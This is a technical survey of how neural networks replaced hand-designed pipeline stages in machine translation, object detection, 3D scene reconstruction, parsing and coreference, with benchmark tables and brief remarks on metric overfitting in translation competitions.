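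*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder, and attention between them. To evaluate it, bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human translator | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
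| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The Google team summarised this as 60% fewer translation errors, which is generous because the raters scored whole sentences and did not count errors. The sentences were also fairly simple, and the raters saw each one in isolation. Even so, the neural system was ahead in every translation direction against a production system that Google had refined for years.

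The same paper has a good example of a score improving when human ratings do not. The team trained the network further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for a score similar to BLEU. On English to French, BLEU rose from 40.4 to 41.2, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

Some hand-designed parts remained. Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so a search for the most probable output favours short sentences. Google's engineers designed a formula to correct for length. They also added a penalty for source words that had received little attention, which served roughly the same purpose as the old decoder's record of which source words it had already translated.

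### How much data the networks needed

The evidence so far came from languages with plenty of translated text. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained phrase-based and neural systems on increasing amounts of English–Spanish text. With 0.4 million words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 BLEU and the neural system 1.6. The neural system moved ahead at about 24 million words (25.7 against 24.7), and with all 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. With a language model built from much more Spanish text, the phrase-based system scored 30.4 on the full data and stayed ahead of the neural system until the training data approached the full amount.

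Many languages lack 24 million translated words, so the result seemed to mean that phrase-based translation would remain the better choice for them. Sennrich and Zhang (2019) disputed this in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*. They argued that researchers had been applying settings meant for large collections to small ones. They tested this on German–English talks.

| System | BLEU, 0.1 million words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
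|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, earlier standard settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Neural, with general improvements to design and training | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| Neural, also tuned for little data | 16.6 | 32.8 |

With standard settings, the neural network still did worse than the phrase-based system when trained on 3.2 million words. After tuning, it did better with only 100,000 words, or about 5,000 sentences. Much of the gain came from simple changes. Cutting the vocabulary of word fragments from 14,000 to 2,000 raised the score on the smallest training set from 7.2 to 12.1, and randomly switching off more of the network during training added several more points.

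The two experiments used different languages and texts, so they don't show a single threshold falling from 24 million words to 100,000. Sennrich and Zhang also gave neither system any extra text, which removed the large language model that had helped the phrase-based system most. But their main claim holds that the earlier crossover depended partly on how people configured the networks. At 100,000 words, the better system led by less than one BLEU point, and a BLEU score of 16 usually means a poor translation, so the choice of method hardly mattered to a user.

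### The second replacement

Google's design did not last long either. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer, a network for translation that dropped the word-by-word encoder state and connected words through attention alone. It later became the basis of large language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text and translate when a user asks them to.

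WMT's report on its 2023 competition was subtitled "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2025 competition all but one of the outside entries used a language model, though several combined it with an older encoder-decoder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no special preparation for the task, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged.

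The human judges scored translations from 0 to 100. For three target languages, they also scored translations from NLLB, a network of 3.3 billion weights built only for translation, and from an anonymous online translation service.

| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Professional translator | Online service | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
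| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 67.2 | 75.6 |

NLLB is small and a few years older than Gemini, so the gap is not due to design alone. Specialisation is still valuable, but teams no longer start with an untrained network and a parallel corpus. Most took an existing language model and trained it further on translations, and one such model, Algharb, with 14 billion weights, won English to Chinese outright.

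More recent figures point the same way. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares the company's own specialised language model with rival translation systems on most of the 2026 WMT language pairs, using two language models as judges. Microsoft's translation service scored 67 out of 100, Tencent's model 86, OpenAI's general model GPT-6.1-Sol 89 and a DeepSeek model 93. The DeepSeek model was also one of the judges. With the other judge, it scored 83, GPT-6.1-Sol 82 and Tencent's model 81, so the ranking among these three is doubtful. Microsoft's service scored 67 again.

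Meanwhile, teams have been building stages around the new models. In 2025, 16 entries had a language model correct or reason about a draft, and 11 generated many translations and picked the one most similar to the rest. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a series of candidate translations, each of which can improve on the last. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme includes a "Controller–Executor–Reducer Agent Harness", several other systems of cooperating agents, and an English to Northern Sami entry built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. Each stage of these new pipelines works on a complete translation and can undo an earlier mistake, unlike the stages of the phrase-based pipeline.

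### What remains unsolved

Machine translation still fails most clearly on languages with little text. Kocmi and colleagues call the output for Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya, largely unusable. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100, and systems often produced Swahili instead. But the professional translation scored only 9.6 and the judges agreed very little, so the test itself may have been at fault. Many systems wrote formal standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Even in Icelandic, which has a long written tradition, the best system scored ten points below the human translator.

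Transcribed speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because of recognition errors. The best English–Estonian system scored 71 on speech and 97 on fiction, though judges who mark errors may miss a flat style. In special tests, systems also had trouble with non-standard spelling, technical terms and grammatical gender. Length was also a problem for some models. GPT-4.1 could translate 97% of the documents in one piece with their paragraphs intact, but Claude 4 did so for 68% and a small Llama model for 27%.

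*Hy-MT3* reports worse results in everyday use than the competition scores suggest. In 5,000 samples from real use, 56% of the translations by Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy error, and 21% omitted or added something. The new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%, but a human translator would still have a good deal to correct.

Progress has become hard to measure. Another Tencent entry in 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on the automatic scores for every language pair but one. Human judges put it in the middle of the field for Japanese and gave it 3 points out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic. Its developers had used similar automatic scores as the reward in training, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap. Human judgement is not fully reliable either. Professional translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and a researcher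 who rechecked the Serbian results found that the judges had marked some correct passages as errors and missed some words that do not exist in Serbian.

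## How learned features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision

In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones within about two years of a competition in 2012. The pipelines built around the hand-designed features lasted longer. Object detectors lost their separate stages one at a time over roughly a decade, and programs that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs still rely on much of the old pipeline.

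### Gradients, visual words and a classifier

Before 2012, a program that sorted photographs into categories usually had three stages. The first measured edges. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), the best-known method, takes a small patch of the image and calculates the gradient at each pixel, which is how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction. If the pixel on the left has a brightness of 50 and the one on the right 90, the difference is 40, and a lamp that added 30 to both would not change it. Gradients therefore vary less with lighting than raw pixels do. SIFT divides the patch into 16 cells and adds up the gradients in each cell for each of eight directions, producing 128 numbers. HOG (histograms of oriented gradients) does much the same on a regular grid over a whole window, so it also captures the rough outline of an object.

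In the second stage, a clustering program sorted patches from many training images into perhaps 4,000 groups, called visual words. A new photograph then became a list of counts, such as 12 patches of word 7 and none of word 8. Counting discards the patches' positions, so engineers often counted separately in different parts of the picture.

The third stage was a classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM), which learned from labelled photographs to separate the categories using these counts. Only this last stage learned from the labels. If the clustering put a bicycle wheel and a dinner plate in the same group, the classifier could not tell them apart.

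### The 2012 ImageNet result

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and passes the results to further layers of filters. Training adjusts all the filters by backpropagating errors in the final category. The cheque reader built by LeCun and colleagues used a convolutional network to recognise characters, but most vision researchers had since moved to SVMs.

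In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a large neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. The training set had 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's top five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. On the 2010 edition of the test, AlexNet's error rate was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published system based on hand-designed SIFT features.

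Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, examined what a network of this design had learned. The filters in its first layer responded to edges and colour contrasts, much like hand-designed features. Deeper in the network, they found units that responded to dog faces, text and red blobs, which have no counterpart in SIFT or HOG.

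Researchers at the competition's workshop argued over whether the result would carry over to other tasks. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues tested this with OverFeat, a public network trained on ImageNet. They left its weights unchanged, described each image with 4,096 numbers from one of its late layers, and trained a simple SVM on those numbers. In a second version, they added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features.

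| Task | Best earlier system without a network | Network features | With the extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (average precision) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes (accuracy, %) | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species (accuracy, %) | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species (accuracy, %) | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The plain features lost on three of the four tasks, so the extra steps mattered. The result was still remarkable because the rival system for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its detectors, and the one for flowers needed each flower to be separated from its background. A hybrid did better still on birds, with a reported 65.0%. It found the parts of the bird with an older method and described them with network features.

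### How object detection lost its stages

An object detector has to draw a box around each object and name it. Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding every object without false alarms. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test, a box counts only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

The leading older design was the deformable part model. It slid a HOG template of the whole object across the image at many sizes, along with smaller templates for parts such as wheels or heads. The part templates could shift a little, but this lowered the score. The model reached 33.7 mAP.

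Girshick and colleagues' R-CNN kept a pipeline but put a neural network in the middle. A hand-written program called selective search merged similar neighbouring areas into about 2,000 candidate regions, or region proposals. The network turned each region into 4,096 numbers, and a separate SVM for each category scored those numbers. Another small model corrected the boxes' edges, and a last step removed duplicate boxes. R-CNN scored 58.5, or 66.0 with the deeper VGG-16 network.

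The clearest evidence that the learned features caused the gain comes from the 2010 edition of the test. R-CNN scored 53.7, while an older system that used the same region proposals with SIFT and visual words scored 35.1. The remaining stages still needed tuning by hand. To train the SVMs, for example, researchers labeled a region "not a car" if its overlap with a car fell below a threshold they had chosen. Raising that threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score by 5 points.

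*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) replaced R-CNN's SVMs and separate box corrector by having the network itself classify each object and adjust its box. It also processed the whole image once and shared the result among all the regions, whereas R-CNN ran the network about 2,000 times per image. Training time fell from 84 hours to 9.5. Training classification and box correction together gave 66.9 mAP, compared with 64.0 for training them one after the other.

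Selective search was now the slowest part. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with a small network that proposed regions from the detector's own features. All three systems below use VGG-16 and the same training images.

| System | Separate stages left | mAP | Time for proposals | Time for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | Proposals, classifiers, box correction, duplicate removal | 66.0 | about 1.5 s | 47 s |
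| Fast R-CNN | Proposals, duplicate removal | 66.9 | about 1.5 s | 0.32 s |
| Faster R-CNN | Duplicate removal | 69.9 | 0.01 s | 0.19 s |

Learned features had roughly doubled accuracy. Moving the other stages into the network added less than four points but made detection over 200 times faster. The last accuracy gain may be even smaller than the table suggests, because Ren and colleagues report that Fast R-CNN scores 68.1 with its released code.

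Faster R-CNN also added a hand-designed part. At every position, the proposal network started from nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes that people had chosen. With only one anchor per position, the score fell to between 65.8 and 66.7. In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues alternated between training the two networks rather than training everything at once, although they found that an approximate form of joint training gave similar accuracy and took 25–50% less time.

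### Removing duplicate boxes

A detector of this kind often puts several boxes around one object. The standard remedy, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

Suppose two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the lower-scoring box. That is correct if both boxes surround the same person, but wrong if the second box surrounds another person standing just behind the first. A threshold above 0.67 would keep both boxes, but it would also let more duplicates through elsewhere. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) observes that this step had mostly "evaded the end-to-end learning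 paradigm" while networks took over the other steps.

Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, removed both NMS and anchors. Their detector, DETR, uses a transformer to output a fixed set of 100 predictions, each of which is either a labelled box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object yᵢ with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing σ with the lowest total cost:

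σ̂ = arg min over σ of Σᵢ L(yᵢ, ŷ_σ(i))

The cost L is low when the prediction gives the right category a high probability and its box fits well. If two predictions land on the dog in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the better one is normally paired with the dog. Training then pushes the duplicate towards "no object", along with the other 97 unmatched predictions. The pairing is not differentiable, but it only determines which errors to measure, so gradients can still flow back through those errors.

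Attention lets the predictions influence one another, which is necessary if only one is to mark the dog. Carion and colleagues checked this by applying NMS to the output of each layer of the decoder, the part of the transformer that produces the boxes. NMS helped after the first layer, where no information had yet passed between the predictions, but slightly lowered the score after the last layers because it deleted correct boxes.

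On COCO, a harder test that averages over several overlap thresholds, DETR scored 42.0, the same as a strengthened Faster R-CNN of the same size. It was much better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and much worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). DETR also took more training. It went through the training images 500 times for this comparison, compared with 109 times for Faster R-CNN. A shorter DETR run of 300 passes took three days on 16 graphics processors.

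Carion and colleagues still used a hand-written rule in DETR. When the network's best guess for a slot was "no object", they replaced it with the second-best guess, which raised the score by 2 points because of how the test counts uncertain boxes. Joint training also did not always help. When they added a part that outlines each object, training it with the rest of the network worked about as well as freezing the network and training only the new part.

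### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Later versions made DETR more efficient. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) reports that one of them, Deformable DETR, trains faster and is more accurate. Others, such as *RF-DETR* (2025), are intended for real-time use.

The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, which are popular for real-time work, never had a separate proposal stage, but from 2015 they relied on non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicate detections. According to Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv10*, researchers at Tsinghua University removed NMS in YOLOv10 in May 2024. The next three versions, from various teams, brought it back. The company Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026, and it can run with or without NMS.

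*Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a shared network with two output parts, both used in training. One learns from several candidate boxes per object and needs non-maximum suppression (NMS) afterwards to remove duplicate detections. The other, which is the default, learns from a single box per object, outputs at most 300 detections and needs no NMS. On COCO, the largest model scores 57.5 with NMS and 56.9 without, and Ultralytics reports gaps of 0.6 to 0.8 points across all five model sizes.

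The hand-written step, NMS, still improves accuracy a little. Removing it makes detection faster and, more importantly, makes its speed more predictable, because NMS takes longer when a scene contains more objects. *YOLO26* (Chakrabarty, 2026) attributes a 43% speed-up on ordinary processors to removing NMS. That figure compares the smallest YOLO26 with the smallest YOLO11, which differ in other ways too, so it doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from removing NMS. Ultralytics' *end2end detection* page lists several formats for embedded chips, including Google's Edge TPU, that still use NMS because they cannot run the newer output part.

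### Rebuilding a scene in three dimensions

Razavian and colleagues also used their network features to find other photographs of the same building or object. In that comparison, they left out systems that checked whether two pictures were geometrically consistent, because they expected those systems to do better. Geometric checks have proved harder to replace than SIFT was in classification.

Structure-from-motion is the standard way to work out a scene's shape and the camera positions from overlapping photographs. It starts with feature matching, which uses SIFT or a similar method to find distinctive points in each photograph and pairs those that look alike. Many pairs are wrong because one window of a building looks much like the next.

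The program therefore has to reject incorrect pairs. If the lens properties are known, five correct pairs are enough to calculate the relative position and orientation of two cameras. The program picks five pairs at random, calculates the camera positions they imply, counts how many other pairs fit, and repeats the process. If half of all pairs are wrong, only one random set of five in 32 is entirely correct (0.5⁵), but 146 attempts give a 99% chance of drawing at least one. The program keeps the result that fits the most pairs and discards the pairs that don't fit it.

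It can then locate each point in space by extending lines from the cameras to where they meet. The lines never meet perfectly, so the last step, bundle adjustment, moves all the cameras and points together to minimise

Σᵢⱼ ‖xᵢⱼ − π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ)‖²

Here xᵢⱼ is where point j appears in photograph i, and π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) is where it should appear if camera i has position and direction Cᵢ and the point lies at Xⱼ. A window corner that appears two pixels from where it should adds 4 to the total. With 1,000 photographs and 100,000 points, the program adjusts about 306,000 numbers at once, six for each camera and three for each point.

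This method avoids two of the usual weaknesses of engineered pipelines. Bundle adjustment revises the earlier estimates to reduce the final error, so small mistakes need not accumulate. And the function π is the known, exact law of perspective, which a network would have to approximate from examples.

The pipeline fails when it has too little to match, as with blank walls or a few photographs that hardly overlap. A network can help because it has learned what rooms and objects usually look like. DUSt3R (2024) takes two photographs, with no information about the cameras, and predicts a 3D position for every pixel. With more photographs, it processes them in pairs, and a separate optimisation then aligns the predictions from each pair.

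VGGT, from 2025, removes that extra step. Its transformer alternates between attention within each picture and attention across all of them, as *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) explains. *VGGT-DP* (2025) lists the outputs, which include the direction, position and field of view of each camera, the distance to every pixel, and the paths of points from one picture to the next. A single pass produces all of these, usually in seconds. Both papers use VGGT's internal features to control robots, much as Razavian and colleagues reused OverFeat's.

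The geometric step is still useful. In the VGGT paper's experiments, bundle adjustment that started from the network's output made the camera positions more accurate but took extra time. Large scenes are also difficult, because attention across pictures compares every part of each picture with every part of the others, so doubling the number of pictures quadruples the comparisons. VGGT-Long, an extension for long videos, cuts the video into overlapping pieces, runs VGGT on each, and aligns the results with a separate optimisation.

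The old pipeline is still the usual choice for surveying and mapping from thousands of detailed photographs. It can handle collections of that size, and surveyors can check the result directly from the remaining error, measured in pixels. The networks also depend on the old pipeline for training data. Co3Dv2, one of VGGT's training sets, consists of videos of everyday objects, with camera positions computed by structure-from-motion.

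## How language models absorbed taggers and parsers

For decades, programs that answered questions about a text or extracted facts from it first analysed its grammar. Taggers and parsers did this analysis mainly to provide input for later stages, and most applications stopped needing them once a single network could do the final task from the words alone. But small dedicated programs still often beat large language models at tagging and parsing themselves.

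### One sentence through the chain

The classical pipeline starts with a tokeniser, which splits text into words and punctuation. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word with a class such as noun or verb, and a parser identifies the grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. A named-entity recogniser finds names and sorts them into people, places and organisations. Coreference resolution links expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Marie Curie" and "she", and relation extraction produces facts such as "Curie, born in, Warsaw". Many systems also include a semantic role labeller, which identifies who did what to whom.

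*Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes how heavily these programs depended on one another. Role labellers needed parse trees, and parsers needed part-of-speech tags. One leading entity recogniser used tags, short phrases from another program, and the output of two other entity recognisers. The standard taggers labelled about 97.2% of words correctly. If their errors were independent, about 57% of 20-word sentences would have every tag right (0.972²⁰).

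A single wrong tag can cause serious errors. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) discusses a sentence that begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where China Today is a television network. If the text had no capital letters and continued "the network gave no reason", a tagger could easily label "today" as an ordinary noun.

| Stage | Correct output | Output after the tagging error |
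|---|---|---|
| Tagger | "today" is part of a name | "today" is an ordinary noun |
| Parser | "china today" is the subject | "china" is the subject, "today" gives the time |
| Entity recogniser | China Today and CNN are organisations | China is a country, CNN is an organisation |
| Role labeller | China Today blacked out the interview | China blacked out the interview |
| Coreference | "the network" is China Today | "the network" is CNN |
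| Relation extraction | China Today blocked CNN and gave no reason | China blocked CNN, and CNN gave no reason |

Every stage after the tagger did something reasonable with its input. CNN was the only organisation left for "the network" to refer to.

### Did a program need to parse?

Researchers debated the need for parsing mainly in semantic role labelling, the task that relied most on the parser. Punyakanok, Roth and Yih (2008), in *The Importance of Syntactic Parsing and Inference in Semantic Role Labeling*, made the most careful case for parsing. Their labeller had four stages. The first, pruning, used the parse tree to list phrases that might play a role for a given verb. The second used a classifier to pick out the phrases that did, and the third used another to label their roles. The last chose the best-scoring combination of labels that broke no rules, such as allowing only one agent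 per verb.

They compared this system with a version that had only shallow parsing, which marks short phrases and clause boundaries but doesn't build a full tree. Both versions used automatic parsers for their features. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of true answers it finds.

| Help given to both versions | Full parsing | Shallow parsing |
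|---|---|---|
| The correct boundaries of every role | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Candidates pruned with human-made parse trees | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| None | 76.3 | 71.1 |

So the full parse was valuable almost entirely for pruning. The shallow version's pruning stage scored higher on its own (39.2 against 36.0), but its candidates often overlapped and differed by only a word or two, which made the next stage's task harder. The pipeline as a whole did worse as a result, as happened with the speech recognisers tuned for word errors.

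Parser errors also lowered scores. With human-made parse trees throughout, the full system scored 86.8, about ten points more than with automatic ones. Punyakanok and colleagues reduced the effect of these errors by running their labeller on six parse trees per sentence, from two parsers, and combining the results. That system scored 77.9 and won a 2005 contest among 19 teams.

Collobert and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-engineered features. They used one general network design for four tasks and initialized it with word representations learned from about 852 million words of unlabelled text. They then added some traditional techniques to measure how much these improved the results.

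| Task | Established system | Network alone | Network with help | Help added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags (accuracy, %) | 97.24 | 97.20 | 97.29 | Word endings |
| Short phrases (F1) | 94.29 | 93.63 | 94.32 | Part-of-speech tags |
| Named entities (F1) | 89.31 | 88.67 | 89.59 | A list of 8,000 names |
| Semantic roles (F1) | 77.92 | 74.15 | 76.06 | One parse tree |

On the first three tasks, decades of feature design added less than a point. On semantic role labeling, the parse tree added about two points, but the network still lost to a rival that used six trees. Supporters of parsing could fairly say that the hardest task still needed it.

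That defence lasted four years, until Zhou and Xu (2015), in *End-to-end Learning of Semantic Role Labeling Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, reached 81.1 on the same test with no parser and no tags. Their network's layers alternate between reading the sentence forwards and backwards. In a small version, going from one layer to eight raised F1 from 65.1 to 78.3. Collobert's network had combined information from a limited window around each word, which suits tagging better than role labelling because a verb and its subject can be far apart.

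He, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Semantic Role Labeling*, raised the score to 83.2 by combining five such networks. Their system also beat Punyakanok's on text unlike the training data, scoring 73.6 to 67.8 on passages from the Brown corpus, which is more varied than the newspaper articles used for training. Marcheggiani, Frolov and Titov (2017), in *A Simple and Accurate Syntax-Agnostic Neural Model for Dependency-based Semantic Role Labeling*, found that their model's advantage over earlier systems was largest on unfamiliar text, where parsers are unreliable.

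Grammar was still relevant, and accurate parses would have helped, but no parser could supply them. He and colleagues found that 94.3% of the phrases their system picked out were also units in the human-made parse trees, which it had never used. When they then penalised answers that conflicted with a parse, human-made trees raised F1 on their development data from 82.7 to 85.0, while the best automatic parser raised it only to 83.2. An older parser made the results worse if the system gave its parses too much weight.

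### Coreference without a parser

Older coreference systems used a parser and hand-written rules to list the expressions that might refer to something. One had 12 patterns just for discarding the "it" of sentences like "it is raining". Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, replaced all this with a network that considers every run of up to ten words. For a span i and an earlier span j, it calculates

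s(i, j) = m(i) + m(j) + a(i, j)

Here m measures how much a span looks like a reference to something, and a measures how well two spans match. Linking i to nothing scores 0, so the model links i to another span only if the best total is positive. In the China Today example, "the network" might score 2 as a reference, "china today" 1.5, and the match between them 1, for a total of 4.5. "Today" alone might score −4 as a reference, which would rule it out.

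The training data marks only which expressions refer to the same thing. When the network misses a correct link, training raises all three terms in that link's score, so the part that finds references learns from errors in the final answer. In the best earlier system, a separate detector discarded more than 9% of the labelled references before training began. The new network's ten-word limit on expressions excluded less than 2%. The network raised F1 from 65.7 to 67.2.

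The program still uses a hand-designed shortcut. An average training document of 454 words contains about 103,000 possible spans, too many to compare in pairs, so the program keeps only the best four for every ten words.

### The old stages inside BERT

These networks still learned each task mostly from its own labelled examples. Google researchers changed this in 2018 with BERT, a transformer trained on 3.3 billion words of English, chiefly by predicting hidden words from the rest of the sentence. Developers could then train it a little further for almost any text task. BERT's initial training used no tags or parse trees, and Tenney and colleagues investigated whether it had still learned the information they contain.

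"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" used probing. It kept BERT's weights fixed, ran labelled sentences through the model, and trained a small classifier to predict a label, such as a part of speech or a semantic role, from BERT's internal numbers. The classifier received only the numbers for the words being labelled, so it could identify "toronto" in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" as a sports team only if the numbers for that word contained information about the rest of the sentence.

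The larger version of BERT has 24 layers, and two measurements located the information among them. In one, the classifier used a weighted average of all the layers, and training chose the weights s_ℓ. The average position, Σ ℓ · s_ℓ, shows which layers were most useful. In the other, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

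Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Suppose a classifier scores 80 on the input words alone, then 86, 90 and 92 as three layers are added. The gains are 6, 4 and 2, so the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×4 + 3×2) / 12, or about 1.7.

Both measurements gave roughly the order of the classical pipeline: parts of speech first, then phrases and grammatical links, then semantic roles, then coreference. Entity names were harder to place, because the model identified many of them in the first layer but needed many more layers for the rest. The order holds only on average, and the stages overlap. Information about meaning was spread across almost the whole network.

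Individual sentences often did not follow this order. For "china today", the classifiers at first favoured an ordinary noun and a date. In later layers they switched to a proper name, then to an organisation, and then labelled that organisation as the one that blacked something out. "Toronto" changed from a city to a team after it had been labelled as the thing being "smoked". A classical chain could not have made either correction, because its tagger and entity recogniser finished before the role labeller started.

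As Tenney and colleagues acknowledge, a successful probe shows that a classifier can extract some information from a model, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. They also tested only one family of models, in English.

Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, tested whether teaching a model to parse improves its performance on other language tasks. They first trained BERT and similar models on sentences annotated by linguists, until the models parsed about as well as the best parsers. They then trained the models for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and common-sense reasoning. Models without the parsing training did about as well. Parsing training helped only when a model trained on English tasks had to work in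 another language, and those gains were small and inconsistent. Extra training on plain text in that language helped about as much.

This is good evidence that training on parsing adds little to a pretrained model, but weaker evidence that the model understands grammar. Glavaš and Vulić point to other researchers' finding that BERT often gives the same answer when the words are scrambled. Parses can still help on tests that demand attention to structure. When *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) gave BERT parsed sentences as input, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 86.6% on one set of sentences with "and", but fell on some tests of word meaning.

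### Booking a table

Dialogue systems that book restaurants or trains also used a pipeline. Suppose a user asks for "a cheap Thai place in the north" and later says "make that the centre". The understanding module turns the new sentence into "area = centre". State tracking combines this with the earlier requests to get "food = Thai, price = cheap, area = centre", and the system searches a database for matches. The policy module chooses what to do next, such as offering one of three matches, and the generation module puts that into words. If state tracking fails to replace "north", the system offers restaurants in the wrong area even if every later module works correctly.

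*Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) contrasts chains of four neural modules with a single model that does all four jobs. In one common design, a language model continues the conversation by writing its current state as text. The software looks up restaurants that match that state and adds them to the text, and the model then writes the reply. One network has replaced four, but it still produces the old intermediate representation because the software needs it to query the database.

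A model trained on a fixed set of conversations has trouble when the restaurant starts delivering. Zhang's alternative leaves a large language model unchanged and gives it one prompt for tracking the state and another containing the policy, so a developer can add a service by editing the prompts. In AnyTOD, another system the thesis describes, an ordinary program carries out the policy and recommends actions, and the language model picks one. The state tracker and the policy, two modules of the old pipeline, have thus returned as hand-written text and code around a general model.

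### Where small, dedicated systems still win

Dedicated parsers still outscore language models in recent comparisons. The usual measure is the share of words that a parser attaches to the right word with the right grammatical label. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026), the dedicated parser Stanza scored 88.0% and the best prompted language model 73.2%. The gap was much smaller on Arabic dialects, where *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (2026) reports 87.5% for a dedicated parser and 85.7% for Google's Gemini. Gemini was ahead in only one of the six varieties, Tunis Arabic.

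Part of the gap between language models and dedicated parsers probably comes from labelling conventions more than grammar. A dedicated parser learns its test's conventions from thousands of annotated sentences, while a language model may have only a prompt. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a few examples to the prompt raised the share of words GPT-5.2 tagged correctly in every detail by 46.5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 still did worse than a dedicated tagger, though newer models have since replaced these two.

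When a sentence is ambiguous, the advantage can shift to the language model. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) tested 20 sentences in which a phrase could belong to either of two words, as in "saw the man with the telescope". GPT-4 resolved 19 correctly and the Stanford parser 10, no better than guessing. The test was small, but the result makes sense because knowledge of the world often settles such cases. Language models also seem to benefit from splitting parsing into the steps that older pipelines used. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) found that they parsed more accurately when told to tag the words first, then link them, then label the links.

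The best model for finding names depends on the text and the hardware. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) compared models small enough to run on a user's own device. On clean news text, a language model with 4 billion weights scored 75.3, and GLiNER-large, a dedicated recogniser about a ninth of its size, scored 73.9. On noisy text with unfamiliar names, GLiNER-large scored 59.9 and the language model scored 50.6. GLiNER-large also never produced output in an invalid format, which matters when a program has to process the result.

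Larger language models can beat BERT-based taggers if developers train them for the task. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested this on medical case reports with 113 categories of entity. After such training, all eight models with at least 13 billion weights beat two BERT-based taggers, provided they had enough room to write out their answers. Without the training, their accuracy was low.

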